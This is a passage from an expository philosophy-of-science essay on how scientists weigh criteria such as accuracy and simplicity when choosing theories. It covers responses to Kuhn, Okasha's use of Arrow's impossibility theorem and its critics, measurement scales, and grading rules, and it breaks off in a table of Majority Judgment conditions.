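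Sankey accepts this limit. He doubts that the criteria have a fixed order of importance, and he finds Kuhn's claim that there is no algorithm "entirely plausible". Scientists must therefore use judgment, which he thinks can be objective if they are impartial. He takes this idea from the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who warned that vanity makes a physicist too indulgent towards his own system and too severe towards other people's. Impartiality would keep a chemist from exaggerating the successes of the phlogiston theory. But one impartial chemist could give accuracy a weight of 0.6 and another a weight of 0.8, and Sankey has no way to tell which is right.

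### Whether scientists choose their values

Norton, in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, thinks Kuhn's reply to his critics repeated the original mistake, and he attributes much of the mistake to the word "values". People normally pursue a value for its own sake and are free to choose it. A pacifist and a militarist can agree on every fact about a war and still disagree about whether to fight it, and neither has to be wrong. If accuracy and simplicity were values of this kind, scientists could disagree about theories in the same way.

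Norton says that scientists use criteria for choosing theories as means of getting closer to the truth, and that whether a criterion works depends on what the world is like. A community that predicted the future from the entrails of animals would predict badly, however sincerely it had chosen the method. Consistency is the easiest criterion to justify this way. A theory that contradicts itself must contain at least one false statement, so anyone who wants the truth has a reason to avoid contradictions.

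Kuhn wrote that he had "no answer at all" to why science keeps producing powerful new ways to predict and control things, because having one would mean solving the problem of induction. Norton calls this a false dilemma, because someone can show that a criterion works in particular cases without solving a general problem about all reasoning from experience.

The best defence of Kuhn's word "value" is McMullin's *Values in Science* (1983), an address to the Philosophy of Science Association. McMullin distinguishes a value as something a person feels drawn to from a value as a property that makes a thing good of its kind. Sharpness is a value in a knife and speed is a value in an antelope, and neither depends on anyone's feelings. Someone assessing a knife must judge both how sharp it is and how much sharpness matters in a knife. With theories, the first kind of judgment gives the scores and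 the second gives the weights.

Norton knows this address but still objects to the word "value", because "criterion" would serve the same purpose without suggesting free choice. He seems right about the word, and right that Kuhn said too little about truth. But Kuhn did say that scientists learn their values partly from experience, which is hard to reconcile with free choice. He also thought that values changed more slowly than theories. If they changed as quickly and as completely, he wrote, "neither could provide justification for the other". McMullin finds it ironic that Shapere, who had criticised Kuhn for subjectivism, later argued that there is no limit in principle to how much the criteria of a good theory could change. Kuhn, by contrast, took accuracy, scope and fruitfulness to be permanent features of science.

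A change of vocabulary would not produce an algorithm either. Norton denies that there are any universal rules of inductive inference. He thinks that simplicity is a useful guide only where it stands in for particular facts about the subject. For example, a doctor who looks for one disease to explain several symptoms is relying on the fact that two rare diseases seldom strike the same person at once. The same preference would mislead the doctor with a very old patient who has many illnesses. If he is right, the proper weight of simplicity differs from one subject to another, and a single formula for all of science would often get it wrong. Norton reaches nearly the same practical conclusion as Kuhn, without supposing that scientists' own preferences play any part.

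The philosopher Helen Longino questions Kuhn's list of values in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*. She collected a different set of virtues from the writings of feminist scientists and philosophers, who had used them to judge theories in biology, economics and other fields. The table compares most of these virtues with Kuhn's.

| Kuhn's value | Longino's alternative | What the alternative favours |
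|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Empirical adequacy | Agreement with the data, as in Kuhn |
| Consistency with accepted theories | Novelty | Theories that depart from accepted ones |
| Simplicity | Ontological heterogeneity | Theories that treat different kinds of things as equally basic |
| Fruitfulness | Applicability to human needs, and diffusion of power | Research that improves people's lives and does not require rare expertise or costly equipment |

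She adds a preference for models in which several factors influence one another over models in which a single factor controls the rest. For example, biologists had often described fertilisation as something an active sperm does to a passive egg. A model of mutual interaction shows the egg's considerable contribution.

Longino says there is no evidence that women naturally think in this way. She defends the list because it helps researchers notice relations of power between men and women that the standard list can hide. In her main example, economists treat a household as one decision-maker and assume that everyone else in it has the same interests as its head. The model is simple because it has only one kind of agent, but it leaves out any conflict between husband and wife, and Longino argues that it indirectly supports welfare policies that assume this kind of family. An economist could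 use simplicity to reject a more complicated model only after showing that simpler theories are more likely to be true. Otherwise, the preference for simplicity brings in a political assumption.

Some of Longino's alternative values are clearly not signs of truth. She says herself that applicability and diffusion of power are more relevant to what scientists should work on than to what they should believe. A defender of the standard list can also reply, as McMullin does, that scientists keep testing a theory after they adopt it, which gradually removes the effects of ambition and ideology. For example, economists can check whether a family's spending changes when the same income goes to the wife instead of the husband. If it does, the household does not behave like one person, and this counts against the simple model that treats it as one on grounds of accuracy, a value already on the standard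 list.

That reply works when the data can separate the two models. But Longino was asking about models that fit the data equally well, and in that case Norton's account of simplicity supports her more than it supports the defender. If simplicity is a good guide only where facts about the subject make it one, the economist has to present those facts. Longino similarly says that there may be good arguments for relying on the standard virtues, but that those arguments hold only in particular contexts.

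Her list raises a problem for an objective function besides the choice of weights. Agreement with accepted theory raises a proposal's score on Kuhn's list but would tend to lower it on hers. Whoever writes the function has to decide whether such agreement counts for or against a proposal before deciding how much weight to give it.

Longino expected readers to worry that this leads to anarchy. She answers that each scientific community has to adopt its own standards and keep them open to criticism. For her, objectivity depends on how the community argues. The community needs public places for criticism, members who change their views in response, shared standards to which critics can appeal, and enough equality that nobody wins by power alone. She admits that this is an ideal. Her answer is in some ways a stricter version of Kuhn's reply, because she specifies who must be able to ask for reasons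 and requires that the answers make a difference.

### How scientists rank the values

Kuhn supported his claim that scientists weight the values differently with historical examples, such as Einstein and Bohr's disagreement over quantum theory. McMullin points out that the two did not disagree about the theory's predictive accuracy. Einstein tended to put simplicity first and thought the theory lacked it, while Bohr gave much more weight to its successful predictions. They also had different beliefs about what the world is like, so the weights explain only part of their disagreement. As two of the most famous physicists of the century, they may also not be typical of scientists.

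Schindler (2022), in *Theoretical Virtues*, asked natural scientists, social scientists and philosophers which virtues they prefer in a theory. All three groups ranked the virtues in a very similar order. He concludes that theory choice is "a much more determinate matter" than some people have suggested. All three groups also cared more about syntactic parsimony (having few and concise basic principles) than about ontological parsimony (assuming few kinds of things), which is the kind of simplicity Longino objected to.

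The groups did differ over whether simplicity is a sign of truth. Social scientists were particularly likely to say it is, while philosophers did not think so. In the preprint of the same paper, Schindler (2021) adds that all the groups saw unifying power as a sign of truth and as independent of simplicity. This matters for reading Kuhn because he defines simplicity as bringing order to phenomena that would otherwise seem isolated, which sounds much more like unifying power.

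These results count against the idea that scientists' priorities vary widely. But scientists who rank values in the same order can still give them different weights. In the earlier example, the scientists who set the weight on accuracy, *w*, at 0.6 and 0.8 both thought accuracy mattered more than simplicity, and would have said so if asked, but they chose different theories.

A shared order does settle some choices that dominance leaves open. Suppose instead that theory A is ahead of theory B by 0.3 on accuracy and behind by only 0.2 on simplicity. Then A has the higher total if

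0.3*w* > 0.2(1 − *w*), which is to say *w* > 0.4.

Everyone who gives accuracy more than half of the weight will choose A, however much more they give it. With two criteria, people who agree on which matters more will choose the same theory whenever its lead on that criterion is at least as large as its deficit on the other. So Schindler is right that a common order makes theory choice more determinate, but how much more depends on how often real theories meet this condition, which a survey of preferences can't measure. Three groups can also rank the criteria similarly while the individuals in each group vary a good deal, and Kuhn's claim was about individuals.

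For *Theoretical Virtues in Scientific Practice*, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi searched JSTOR, a digital library of journals and books, in December 2019 for words such as "accurate", "simple" and "fruitful" within ten words of "hypothesis", "model" or "theory". The search covered nine subjects, ranging from astronomy and botany to sociology. Scientists used such words less than 30 percent of the time when writing about models, less than 20 percent for theories and less than 15 percent for hypotheses. They mentioned accuracy, consistency and simplicity most often, though which of the three came first could depend on whether they were discussing a hypothesis, a theory or a model.

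Mizrahi thought that if virtues guide scientists' choices, they should come up often in print, so he would count infrequent mentions as some evidence against their importance. That inference seems weak, because most scientific papers do not choose between rival theories, and authors seldom mention a standard that all their readers take for granted.

The search terms are also rough. Mizrahi counted "consistent" as a sign of consistency, but when scientists call their results consistent with a hypothesis, they usually mean that the results fit it, which Kuhn would call accuracy. He also counted "fertility" as a sign of fruitfulness, so a sociologist's mention of fertility in a model of birth rates could be counted as praise for the model. How often scientists mention simplicity is also weak evidence of how much accuracy they would give up for it.

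To measure how differently scientists weigh accuracy and simplicity, researchers would have to give them pairs of imaginary theories, one more accurate and the other simpler, and vary the gap until each scientist switched from one to the other. The switching points would show how much the weights differ, at least for scientists willing to treat simplicity as a quantity.

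## Arrow's theorem applied to theory choice

Weighting the criteria would take a lot of work, because we would have to find out how much accuracy each scientist would give up for simplicity. We could instead use only how the theories rank on each criterion, and count each ranking as a vote. Suppose three theories rank as follows.

| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | T1 | T2 | T3 |
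| Accuracy | T2 | T3 | T1 |
| Scope | T3 | T1 | T2 |

Majority rule ranks one theory above another if the first is ahead on more of the criteria. T1 is ahead of T2 on simplicity and scope, so T1 beats T2 by two criteria to one. T2 is ahead of T3 on simplicity and accuracy, so T2 beats T3. But T3 is ahead of T1 on accuracy and scope, so T3 beats T1. The result is a cycle, and whichever theory a scientist picks, another beats it two to one.

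No objective function can reproduce these verdicts, because it would have to score T1 above T2, T2 above T3, and T3 above T1. One response is to accept that the verdicts are cyclic. *Intransitivity of ‘Is a Better Theory Than’* argues that when there are several criteria, a theory can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third. If so, there is no overall ranking in such cases for an objective function to express.

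The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that any rule for combining voters' rankings, not just majority rule, violates at least one of four conditions that all seem reasonable. In 2011 Okasha applied the theorem to science, treating the criteria as voters and the rival theories as candidates.

### Arrow's four conditions

A profile is a list of rankings of the same theories, one for each criterion, like the table above. Each ranking may contain ties, but it must compare every pair of theories and be consistent across pairs. If it places A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it must place A at least as high as C. A theory-choice rule takes a profile and returns one overall ranking of the same kind. It receives no information about how far apart the theories are on each criterion.

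Scientists can sometimes say only which of two theories does better on a criterion, not by how much. Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, gives the example of Darwin's theory in 1859. Its notion of fitness was vague and it did not explain how heredity works, so nobody could have said exactly how well it fitted the data or how simple it was. A biologist might still have judged that it fitted the data better than a rival did.

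Okasha argues that a reasonable rule should meet the same four conditions that Arrow set for voting. The first is unrestricted domain, which requires the rule to return an overall ranking for every possible profile. Majority rule fails this condition because it ranks the theories in a circle for the profile in the table. Weak Pareto requires that a theory ahead of a rival on every criterion also be ahead of it overall. This is slightly weaker than the ban on choosing dominated theories, which also covers cases where the two theories are level on some criteria. Non-dictatorship requires that there be no single criterion on which a lead always guarantees a lead overall.

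The remaining condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that the overall order of two theories depend only on how those two compare on each criterion, so where a third theory ranks can't affect it.

A points system can break this condition. Suppose only simplicity and accuracy count, and a theory gets two points for coming first on a criterion, one for second and none for third. From best to worst, the order is T1, T2, T3 on simplicity and T2, T3, T1 on accuracy, so T2 leads T1 by three points to two. New measurements then show that T1 is more accurate than T3, though still less accurate than T2. T1 gains a point for overtaking T3 and draws level with T2, even though T1 is still simpler and less accurate than T2, as it was before the measurements.

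Someone could defend the points system by saying that if T1 has overtaken T3, it has probably come closer to T2 as well. But T3 might equally have got worse, and we cannot tell which from the rankings. Okasha admits that economists have disputed the independence condition. Some would relax it when deciding how to divide an economy's goods, but he thinks their reasons are unlikely to apply to choosing between theories.

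By Arrow's theorem, no rule meets all four conditions if there are at least three theories and a finite number of criteria. Any rule that meets the three conditions other than non-dictatorship has a dictator.

Okasha points out that Arrow's theorem, if it applies to theory choice, would refute Kuhn. It would also take away Kuhn's defence of scientists who disagree, since none of them could be using an acceptable algorithm.

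### Why the theorem holds

Morreau gives a short proof of a related theorem, adapted from one by the economist John Geanakoplos, and the same idea works here. It relies on a preliminary result, not proved here, that a rule meeting the first two conditions and independence must treat all pairs of theories alike. If X compares with Y on each criterion exactly as P compares with Q, and there are no ties, the rule must rank X against Y the same way it ranks P against Q.

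Now suppose that Y is ahead of X on simplicity, accuracy and scope. By weak Pareto, Y wins. Change the profile one criterion at a time, so that X is ahead first on simplicity, then on accuracy too, and finally on scope as well. At the end X has to win, so at some point along the way Y must have stopped winning. Suppose this happened when accuracy changed. Then we know two things about the rule:

- If X is ahead of Y on simplicity only, Y wins.
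- If X is ahead of Y on simplicity and accuracy but not scope, X wins or ties.

Next, take any two theories P and Q such that P is more accurate than Q. We assume nothing about how they compare on simplicity and scope. Because the domain is unrestricted, it includes a profile with a third theory, R, which is simpler than both, has less scope than both, and lies between them in accuracy.

R is ahead of Q on simplicity and accuracy, so R beats or ties with Q. R is ahead of P only on simplicity, so P beats R. P must therefore rank above Q. By independence, R's position can't affect how P and Q are ranked, so P beats Q whenever P is more accurate, even if Q is simpler and has wider scope. This makes accuracy a dictator. If Y had stopped winning when simplicity or scope changed, that criterion would have been the dictator instead.

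### The ways out that Okasha rejects

With only two theories there is no R, so the proof does not work. Majority rule then meets all four conditions. Kuhn's examples are mostly contests between two theories, such as oxygen and phlogiston, but Okasha argues that many scientific choices involve more than two options. Climate scientists compare many models, and a researcher who finds a correlation between two quantities has to consider whether the first causes the second, the second causes the first, or something else causes both. Even the astronomers of 1600 could choose Brahe's system as well as Ptolemy's or Copernicus's.

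A strict empiricist might accept accuracy as a dictator. The rule would rank theories by their fit with the data and use the other criteria only to break ties. This satisfies every condition except non-dictatorship. But someone still has to decide which criterion breaks ties first. On Kuhn's verdicts for 1600, using consistency would have favoured Ptolemy, and using the number of circles would have favoured Copernicus.

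Okasha's more important objection is that real data contain errors. Suppose a quantity rises in a straight line and someone measures it ten times, with a small error each time. A sufficiently complicated curve will pass through all ten points, while the true line will miss most of them. The curve fits the data better but will probably predict an eleventh measurement less accurately, a problem statisticians call overfitting. Morreau adds that scientists should balance fit against simplicity because they value accuracy so highly, since this balance gives them accurate predictions in the long run.

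A scientist deciding which theory to accept may only need to know which is best, not how all of them rank. Okasha says that this doesn't help much, because similar impossibility results return once we require choices to be consistent with one another. In the opening example, suppose we settle pairs by majority and pick T1 as the best of the three. If we then drop T2, T1 should still be the best, but it loses to T3 two to one. The same kind of problem arises if we pick T2 or T3 instead. We could call all three joint best, but then T2 would be one of the best of the three and yet lose to T1 when we compared only those two.

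Okasha also considered whether some profiles might be impossible, for example because every gain in simplicity reduces accuracy. He thought this unlikely to be true in general, and even if it were, he saw no guarantee that it would rule out the right profiles to avoid Arrow's impossibility result.

### Simplicity does not depend on the data

Morreau thinks Okasha dismissed this last way out too quickly. Voters can change their minds about candidates, so it makes sense to require that an election rule handle any set of votes. But how simple a theory is depends only on the theory. No observation could have changed the number of circles in Copernicus's system or in Ptolemy's. Profiles in which Ptolemy's has fewer are therefore impossible, and it makes little sense to require a rule to handle them.

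He illustrates the point with a small model called Toy Science. The model has a set of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be, and the distance between two worlds measures how different they are. A theory is the set of worlds it allows, and the data are also a set of worlds. A theory fits the data perfectly if the two sets share a world. Otherwise, the farther apart their closest members are, the worse the fit. Each world has a degree of complexity, and a theory is as complex as the simplest world it allows. For example, a theory that leaves open whether there are immaterial souls is as simple as one that denies them, because it also allows worlds without them.

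Take three worlds, u, v and w. There are seven ways to choose one or more of them, which gives seven theories. Seven theories can be ranked in 47,293 ways, counting ties. With two criteria, fit and simplicity, an unrestricted domain therefore contains

47,293² = 2,236,627,849 profiles.

In the model, though, a profile changes only if the data change. Morreau lets the data be any nonempty selection from nine worlds, the original three and six more between them. There are 2⁹ − 1 = 511 such selections, so at most 511 profiles can occur. That is fewer than one in four million of the profiles that Arrow's condition requires.

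Many profiles are impossible because the order of simplicity never changes, and others because some theories are logically stronger than others. The theory that allows only u can never fit the data better than the theory that allows u or v. Similarly, in statistics, a straight line is a parabola whose squared term is zero, so the best parabola always fits a set of points at least as well as the best straight line.

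A toy model can't show how many profiles are possible in physics or biology. But the argument about simplicity doesn't depend on the model, and it may apply to other criteria too. Schindler uses the example of scope. Einstein's general relativity has more scope than Newton's theory, and this is simply a fact about the two theories.

Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, called this a "well-taken criticism" and admitted that he had overlooked the point. He wondered whether simplicity is as fixed as Morreau thinks. People still speak of Darwin's theory although biologists have changed it a great deal, so perhaps a theory can become simpler and remain the same theory. But he was inclined to agree that criteria such as simplicity are fixed, and that unrestricted domain is the wrong condition for them.

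None of this helps majority rule. If three theories have the simplicity and scope rankings in the opening table, those rankings are fixed, but the data can still rank the theories by accuracy in a way that produces a majority cycle. Morreau's objection means that some other rule might work, but it doesn't supply one.

Okasha's main reservation was that the impossibility result doesn't depend on a domain as large as Arrow's, since economists have found many smaller domains on which the other three conditions still can't all hold. He described the simplest relevant case, which has two criteria, with the ranking of theories by simplicity fixed and the ranking by accuracy able to take any order. He said he did not know whether any rule could meet the conditions in that case.

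A rule can satisfy Arrow's conditions if the simplicity ranking stays the same whatever the data. Nguyen (2019), in *The limitations of the Arrovian consistency of domains with a fixed preference*, points out that this follows from a 2006 result by Sakai and Shimoji. For example, a rule could always put the simplest theory first and rank the others by accuracy. With three or more theories, no two of them equally simple, this rule always returns a ranking, respects weak Pareto, and looks at only two theories at a time. Neither criterion is a dictator, because accuracy can't move the simplest theory and simplicity doesn't affect the order of the rest.

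Nobody would want to use this rule, since it would rank the simplest theory first however badly that theory predicted. The alternatives have a similar defect. Okasha reports a proof by the economist John Weymark that, if neither criterion has ties, any three theories include at least one pair whose ranking a single criterion always determines. Nguyen also proves a limit on how such rules can treat any three theories.

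Suppose T1 is simpler than T2, so that only their order of accuracy can vary. If T2 is more accurate, the rule has to rank the two theories the same way every time, whether T2 is slightly or enormously more accurate. It could always rank T1 higher, always rank T2 higher or always rank them level, but it can't rank theories level whenever the two criteria conflict without contradicting itself. Suppose T1 is simpler than T2 and T2 is simpler than T3, while the order of accuracy is T2, T3, T1. The rule would then have to rank T1 level with both T2 and T3, which would make T2 and T3 level with each other, although T2 beats T3 on both criteria.

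### Using one rule for many sets of theories

Morreau himself found that part of the threat from Arrow's theorem returns if a rule must treat different theories in the same way, a requirement he calls neutrality. If T1 compares with T2 on every criterion exactly as T3 compares with T4, a neutral rule must rank both pairs the same way, even if the data differ. In the proof of Arrow's theorem, neutrality follows from the other conditions. When the domain is restricted, it no longer follows and must be required separately.

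The proof needed a theory R that stood in a particular relation to P and Q. If simplicity is fixed, new data can't make R simpler. But three other theories may compare in the way the proof requires, and a neutral rule must rank P and Q as it ranks the matching pair among those three. Morreau calls a domain rich if, for every possible pattern of three theories across the criteria, it contains three theories that fit the pattern. He proves that, with finitely many criteria, no rule on a rich domain can satisfy neutrality, weak Pareto and non-dictatorship together.

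He then builds a rich domain in Toy Science with just twelve theories, in four groups of three. In one group all three are equally simple, in another the two simplest are tied, in another the two most complex are tied, and in the last there are no ties. These are the only ways to rank three theories by simplicity, apart from swapping their names. Thirteen sets of data for each group produce all thirteen possible rankings by fit. So 52 sets of data are enough to restore the impossibility, even though the simplicity of each theory never changes.

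Morreau leaves open whether real domains are rich, which depends on the actual theories in them. Whether a rule should be neutral is also debatable. Morreau sees no reason why simplicity should matter as much in ecology as in physics, and Norton would presumably agree. Within a single field, however, Morreau thinks neutrality is part of choosing on principle. A biologist who let simplicity outweigh fit for one pair of models, but did the opposite for a similar pair, would need to explain the difference to her colleagues.

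Neutrality is particularly hard to give up for anyone who wants an objective function, because they want to apply one formula to many cases. Boyer-Kassem makes a similar practical argument against Morreau. Even if the facts about each set of theories are fixed, scientists want a rule they can use for any theories and criteria, and the facts vary a great deal across those situations. A funding body can't write a new formula for every pair of proposals. The more widely it intends to use its formula, the less Morreau's objection protects it from Arrow's theorem.

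### Asking less of a rational choice

Other philosophers accept the theorem but deny that it makes scientists irrational. Bradley (2013), in *Rational theory choice*, argues that Okasha's conclusion doesn't follow because rationality requires scientists to rule out certain theories, but not to rank all of them. Of the three imaginary theories scored earlier, for example, a rational scientist might have to exclude only C, which B dominated, and could choose between A and B using their own weights. Bradley thinks this fits what Kuhn believed.

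It seems close to Kuhn's view, but it may not rule out much. A standard that excluded only theories worse than a rival on all three criteria would permit every theory in the opening circle. Bradley argues that further assumptions about the possible theories can give rationality more content. Even so, a funding body with money for one proposal would still have to choose among the rationally permissible ones.

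*Scientific rationality by degrees*, by Alexandru Marcoci and James Nguyen, rejects the idea that theory choice is either completely rational or not rational at all. Arrow's conditions disqualify a rule that fails on even one profile. With three theories, three criteria and no ties, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles, and majority rule produces a cycle on only 12 of them. Marcoci and Nguyen think it would be irrationally cautious to reject a rule because it failed in one case out of 216. This is reasonable, but scientists may meet the bad profiles more or less often than 12 times in 216.

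Marcoci and Nguyen also use Kuhn's claim that the criteria are ambiguous. They object that Okasha's proposal to split an ambiguous criterion makes every scientist use all of its meanings at once, whereas Kuhn's scientists disagree about which meaning to use. They argue that a scientist whose rankings lead to a circle may reinterpret a criterion slightly.

If the scientist in the opening example moves T1 just ahead of T3 on scope, the circle disappears and majority rule ranks the theories T1, T2, T3. Marcoci and Nguyen found that with three theories and three criteria, swapping two neighbouring theories on one criterion can always remove the circle. With five theories and three criteria, about 88 percent of profiles either have no circle or can lose it with one such swap. The figure rises to about 94 percent if the scientist may make one swap on each of two criteria, and to 100 percent if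 she may make two on each.

However, she could also have swapped T1 and T2 on simplicity, which puts T2 on top, or T2 and T3 on accuracy, which puts T3 on top. Any of the three theories can win, depending on which criterion she reinterprets. So ambiguity lets the rule avoid circles, but it also lets scientists with the same starting point reach different rankings, which is Kuhn's original position. A scientist who already prefers T2 might also decide that she had misunderstood simplicity because reinterpreting it makes T2 win.

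Cosstick (2021), in *Helpful Scientific Rationality*, suggests that scientists can use the framework to find the source of a disagreement by dividing the choice into stages. Two scientists might rank the theories differently on simplicity, for example, or they might agree on all the rankings but combine them differently. They would need different arguments to persuade each other in each case.

### What rankings leave out

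The theorem applies only to rules that take rankings alone as input. The weighted sum V(*T*) uses scores, so the theorem does not apply to it. The sum gives a total for any set of scores, ranks a theory first if it scores highest on every criterion, and compares two theories independently of any third. As long as each criterion has some weight, a large enough lead on one can outweigh a small lead on another, so no criterion is a dictator.

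The scientist who gave accuracy a weight of 0.6 preferred B to A. Suppose new experiments reduce B's accuracy from 0.7 to 0.3. B's total falls from 0.74 to 0.50, below A's 0.66, and the scientist switches to A. The rankings have not changed, since A is still more accurate and B is still simpler. A rule that used only the rankings and satisfied independence would have to give the same verdict both times.

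Arrow's theorem shows that no objective function for science built from rankings alone can meet all four conditions, but it does not show that science can't have an objective function. A funding body builds its scores from rankings alone if it asks reviewers to rank proposals on several criteria and then turns the ranks into points. Every proposal gets a total, but the order of two proposals can depend on where the reviewers rank a third.

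Okasha prefers to escape the theorem by giving the rule more information than rankings, which he thinks scientists have in some cases but not others. Stegenga (2015) doubts that this works, and *Is Theory Choice Using Epistemic Virtues Possible?* argues that scientists would have to draw implausibly fine distinctions between theories. The weighted sum also requires them to compare a difference in simplicity with a difference in accuracy.

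## Scales, grades and the comparison of one criterion with another

The weighted sum escapes Arrow's theorem because it uses scores, but changing the units of those scores can change which theory wins. Suppose theory A has an average error of 10 centimetres and 20 parameters, which are numbers scientists adjust to fit a theory to the data. Theory B has an average error of 14 centimetres and 10 parameters. Less error and fewer parameters are both better, so a simple loss adds the two figures, and the theory with the smaller total wins.

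| Theory | Error | Parameters | Total, error in centimetres | Total, error in millimetres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 cm | 20 | 30 | 120 |
| B | 14 cm | 10 | 24 | 150 |

B wins if we measure error in centimetres and A wins if we measure it in millimetres, although nothing about either theory has changed.

We can repair the sum with a weight. Let λ be the amount of extra error that scientists would accept to remove one parameter, so that the loss is error + λ × parameters. The centimetre column sets λ at 1 centimetre per parameter. Switching to millimetres raises λ to 10, which gives totals of 300 for A and 240 for B, so B still wins. A wins only if λ is below 0.4 centimetres per parameter. Setting λ requires comparing an amount of one criterion with an amount of another.

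### Four kinds of scale

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen argued that Arrow's theorem holds largely because Arrow's rules are given so little information. Sen replaced each person's ranking with numbers for how well off that person would be under each option, then asked which comparisons between the numbers are meaningful. Okasha does the same for theory choice, replacing each criterion's ranking of theories with scores. The scale determines which comparisons between those scores are meaningful.

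| Scale | Changes that lose no information | What has meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Which is ahead | Places in a race |
| Cardinal | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant | Also how differences compare in size | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive number | Also proportions | Length |
| Absolute | None | The number itself | A count of parameters |

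A good rule should give the same result after any change that loses no information. The unweighted sum of error and number of parameters fails this test, because switching from centimetres to millimetres loses no information about length but can change the result.

Sen found that cardinal scores are not enough on their own to escape Arrow's theorem, even though they can show that one lead is larger than another. Suppose T1 scores 9 on accuracy and T2 scores 7. If accuracy has its own cardinal scale, we may multiply every accuracy score by 50, which turns a lead of 2 into a lead of 100. We can turn any two unequal scores into any other two in the same order by choosing a suitable multiplier and adding a constant. A third theory would give us something to measure the lead against, because we could say that T1 leads T2 by twice as much as T2 leads T3. But under independence of irrelevant alternatives,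 the rule can't use T3's scores when it compares T1 with T2. It can use only which of the two is ahead on each criterion, so Arrow's theorem still applies.

The solution is to allow comparisons between criteria. If a point of accuracy is worth a fixed number of points of simplicity, we can stretch the accuracy scale only if we stretch the simplicity scale by the same factor, and the weighted sum then ranks the theories the same way before and after.

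Ratio scales allow a more limited comparison, even if each criterion keeps its own unit. Moving from A to B in the opening example raises the error by 40 percent and cuts the number of parameters by 50 percent, and these percentages are the same in centimetres and millimetres. If the loss is error multiplied by the number of parameters, the ranking depends only on such proportions. The loss is 200 for A and 140 for B in centimetres, and 2,000 and 1,400 in millimetres, so B has the lower loss in either unit. Okasha cites a 1997 result by Kai-yuen Tsui and John Weymark that rules of this kind can meet Arrow's conditions, restated for scores, if no score is negative.

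### Which criteria reach which scale

Okasha thinks the right scale depends on the criterion and the kind of problem. When statisticians fit a line to data, they usually measure its fit by the sum of squares, which is the total of the squared distances between each observation and the line's prediction. If the observations are lengths, this gives a ratio scale, so it makes sense to say that one line fits three times as well as another. The number of parameters is an absolute measure of simplicity. A straight line, *y* = *ax* + *b*, has two, and a parabola, *y* = *ax*² + *bx* + *c*, has three.

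Scope might be measurable on a ratio scale if we could compare differences in scope and make sense of a theory with zero scope. Fruitfulness can hardly be measured on more than an ordinal scale. A chemist might judge that the oxygen theory was more fruitful than the phlogiston theory, but Stegenga thinks it would be meaningless to add that the difference in fruitfulness was larger than the one between Aristotle's theory of motion and a medieval rival.

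Stegenga's main objection is that examples like the parabola cover very little of science. In the 1940s biologists debated whether genes were made of protein or of DNA, and neither theory had any parameters to count. He also calls the sum of squares a convention, since statisticians could use the fourth power of each distance instead. The choice can change which theory fits better. Suppose theory A's distances from three observations are 4, 0 and 0, and theory B's are 3, 3 and 0. The sum of squares is 16 for A and 18 for B, so A fits better. With fourth powers the totals are 256 and 162, so B fits better.

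Stegenga thinks that if some criteria are ordinal and others are not, scientists have to put them on the same scale before comparing them. He says one non-arbitrary way to do this is to reduce everything to rankings, but that makes Arrow's theorem apply again. Okasha replies that criteria don't need to share a scale, because separate ratio scales already allow percentage comparisons. He also thinks "entirely conventional" is an exaggeration, since the sum of squares has many desirable properties. But he agrees that the escape from Arrow's theorem works only in some cases, and says he had claimed no more than that.

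Okasha is right about ratio scales, but his reply doesn't help with fruitfulness. We might try giving the more fruitful theory a fixed advantage, so that a less fruitful rival has to fit the data at least twice as well to beat it. Suppose T1 is more fruitful than T2, which is more fruitful than T3, and their scores for fit are 4, 6 and 9. T2 fits only 1.5 times as well as T1, and T3 only 1.5 times as well as T2, so T1 beats T2 and T2 beats T3. But T3 fits 2.25 times as well as T1, so T3 beats T1, which creates a circle like the one majority rule produced. Okasha mentions two papers by the economist Anna Khmelnitskaya, one written with Weymark, that study mixed scales and could be applied to theory choice.

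Okasha and Stegenga also disagree about Bayes' rule. Okasha offers it as an example of an escape from Arrow's theorem because its inputs are probabilities, which lie on an absolute scale. Stegenga asks where simplicity, scope and fruitfulness enter. Scientists might use them to arrive at the probabilities, but they would then need a rule for turning several criteria into one probability, and Arrow's conditions would apply to that rule. Okasha answers that he was interested in any method that combines conflicting criteria, not in Kuhn's list in particular. That is a fair defence of the example, but Stegenga's objection still applies to anyone who wants to use Kuhn's list. Okasha himself allows that scientists may be able to make only ordinal comparisons in choices as large as the ones Kuhn studied.

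Philosophers have not settled which scales suit which criteria. In the call for its 2025 workshop *Epistemic values and their scales*, the Université de Poitiers asked whether numerical scales are the gold standard or qualitative grades can be just as defensible.

### Grades with points attached

A grade carries more information than a rank. The simplest of three theories may still be complicated, which a ranking can't show. A scientist can show it by grading the theory as only fair on simplicity, without putting a number on it.

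Gaertner and Wüthrich (2015), in *Evaluating Competing Theories via a Common Language of Qualitative Verdicts*, start from a committee that sorts research proposals into categories. In their method, a scientist gives each theory one of five verdicts on each criterion, from "very high" (five points) down to "insufficient" (one point). The theory with the highest total wins.

The criteria become comparable because a verdict has to mean the same thing wherever it is applied ("sufficient means sufficient"), though the requirements for earning it can differ. A physicist might call a theory's accuracy high if its predictions are right to a certain number of decimals, and its simplicity high if she can write the solution of its main equation as an explicit formula. What counts as high also depends on the project, so a sociologist who studies migration can set a different standard of accuracy.

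Gaertner and Wüthrich show that the overall ranking of theories can depend on how many verdicts are available. Two scientists, Anna and Peter, agree that theory T1 is better than T2 on one criterion and worse on the other two. Anna uses three verdicts, "high", "sufficient" and "insufficient", worth 3, 2 and 1 points. She gives T1 one "high" and two "insufficients" (3 + 1 + 1 = 5) and T2 one "insufficient" and two "sufficients" (1 + 2 + 2 = 5), so the theories tie. Peter has only "high" and "insufficient", worth 2 points and 1. He gives T1 one "high" and two "insufficients" (2 + 1 + 1 = 4) and T2 one "insufficient" and two "highs" (1 + 2 + 2 = 5), so he prefers T2.

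### Majority Judgment

Boyer-Kassem wants to use grades without turning them into points. The proposal starts from eight conditions for a rule that ranks theories by their grades. These conditions are adapted from Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki's work on elections.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Grades | The rule uses the grades and not rankings |
| Unrestricted domain | A scientist may give any grade on any criterion |
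| Anonymity | The order in which we list the criteria, each with its weight, makes no difference |
| Neutrality | The order in which we list the theories makes no difference |
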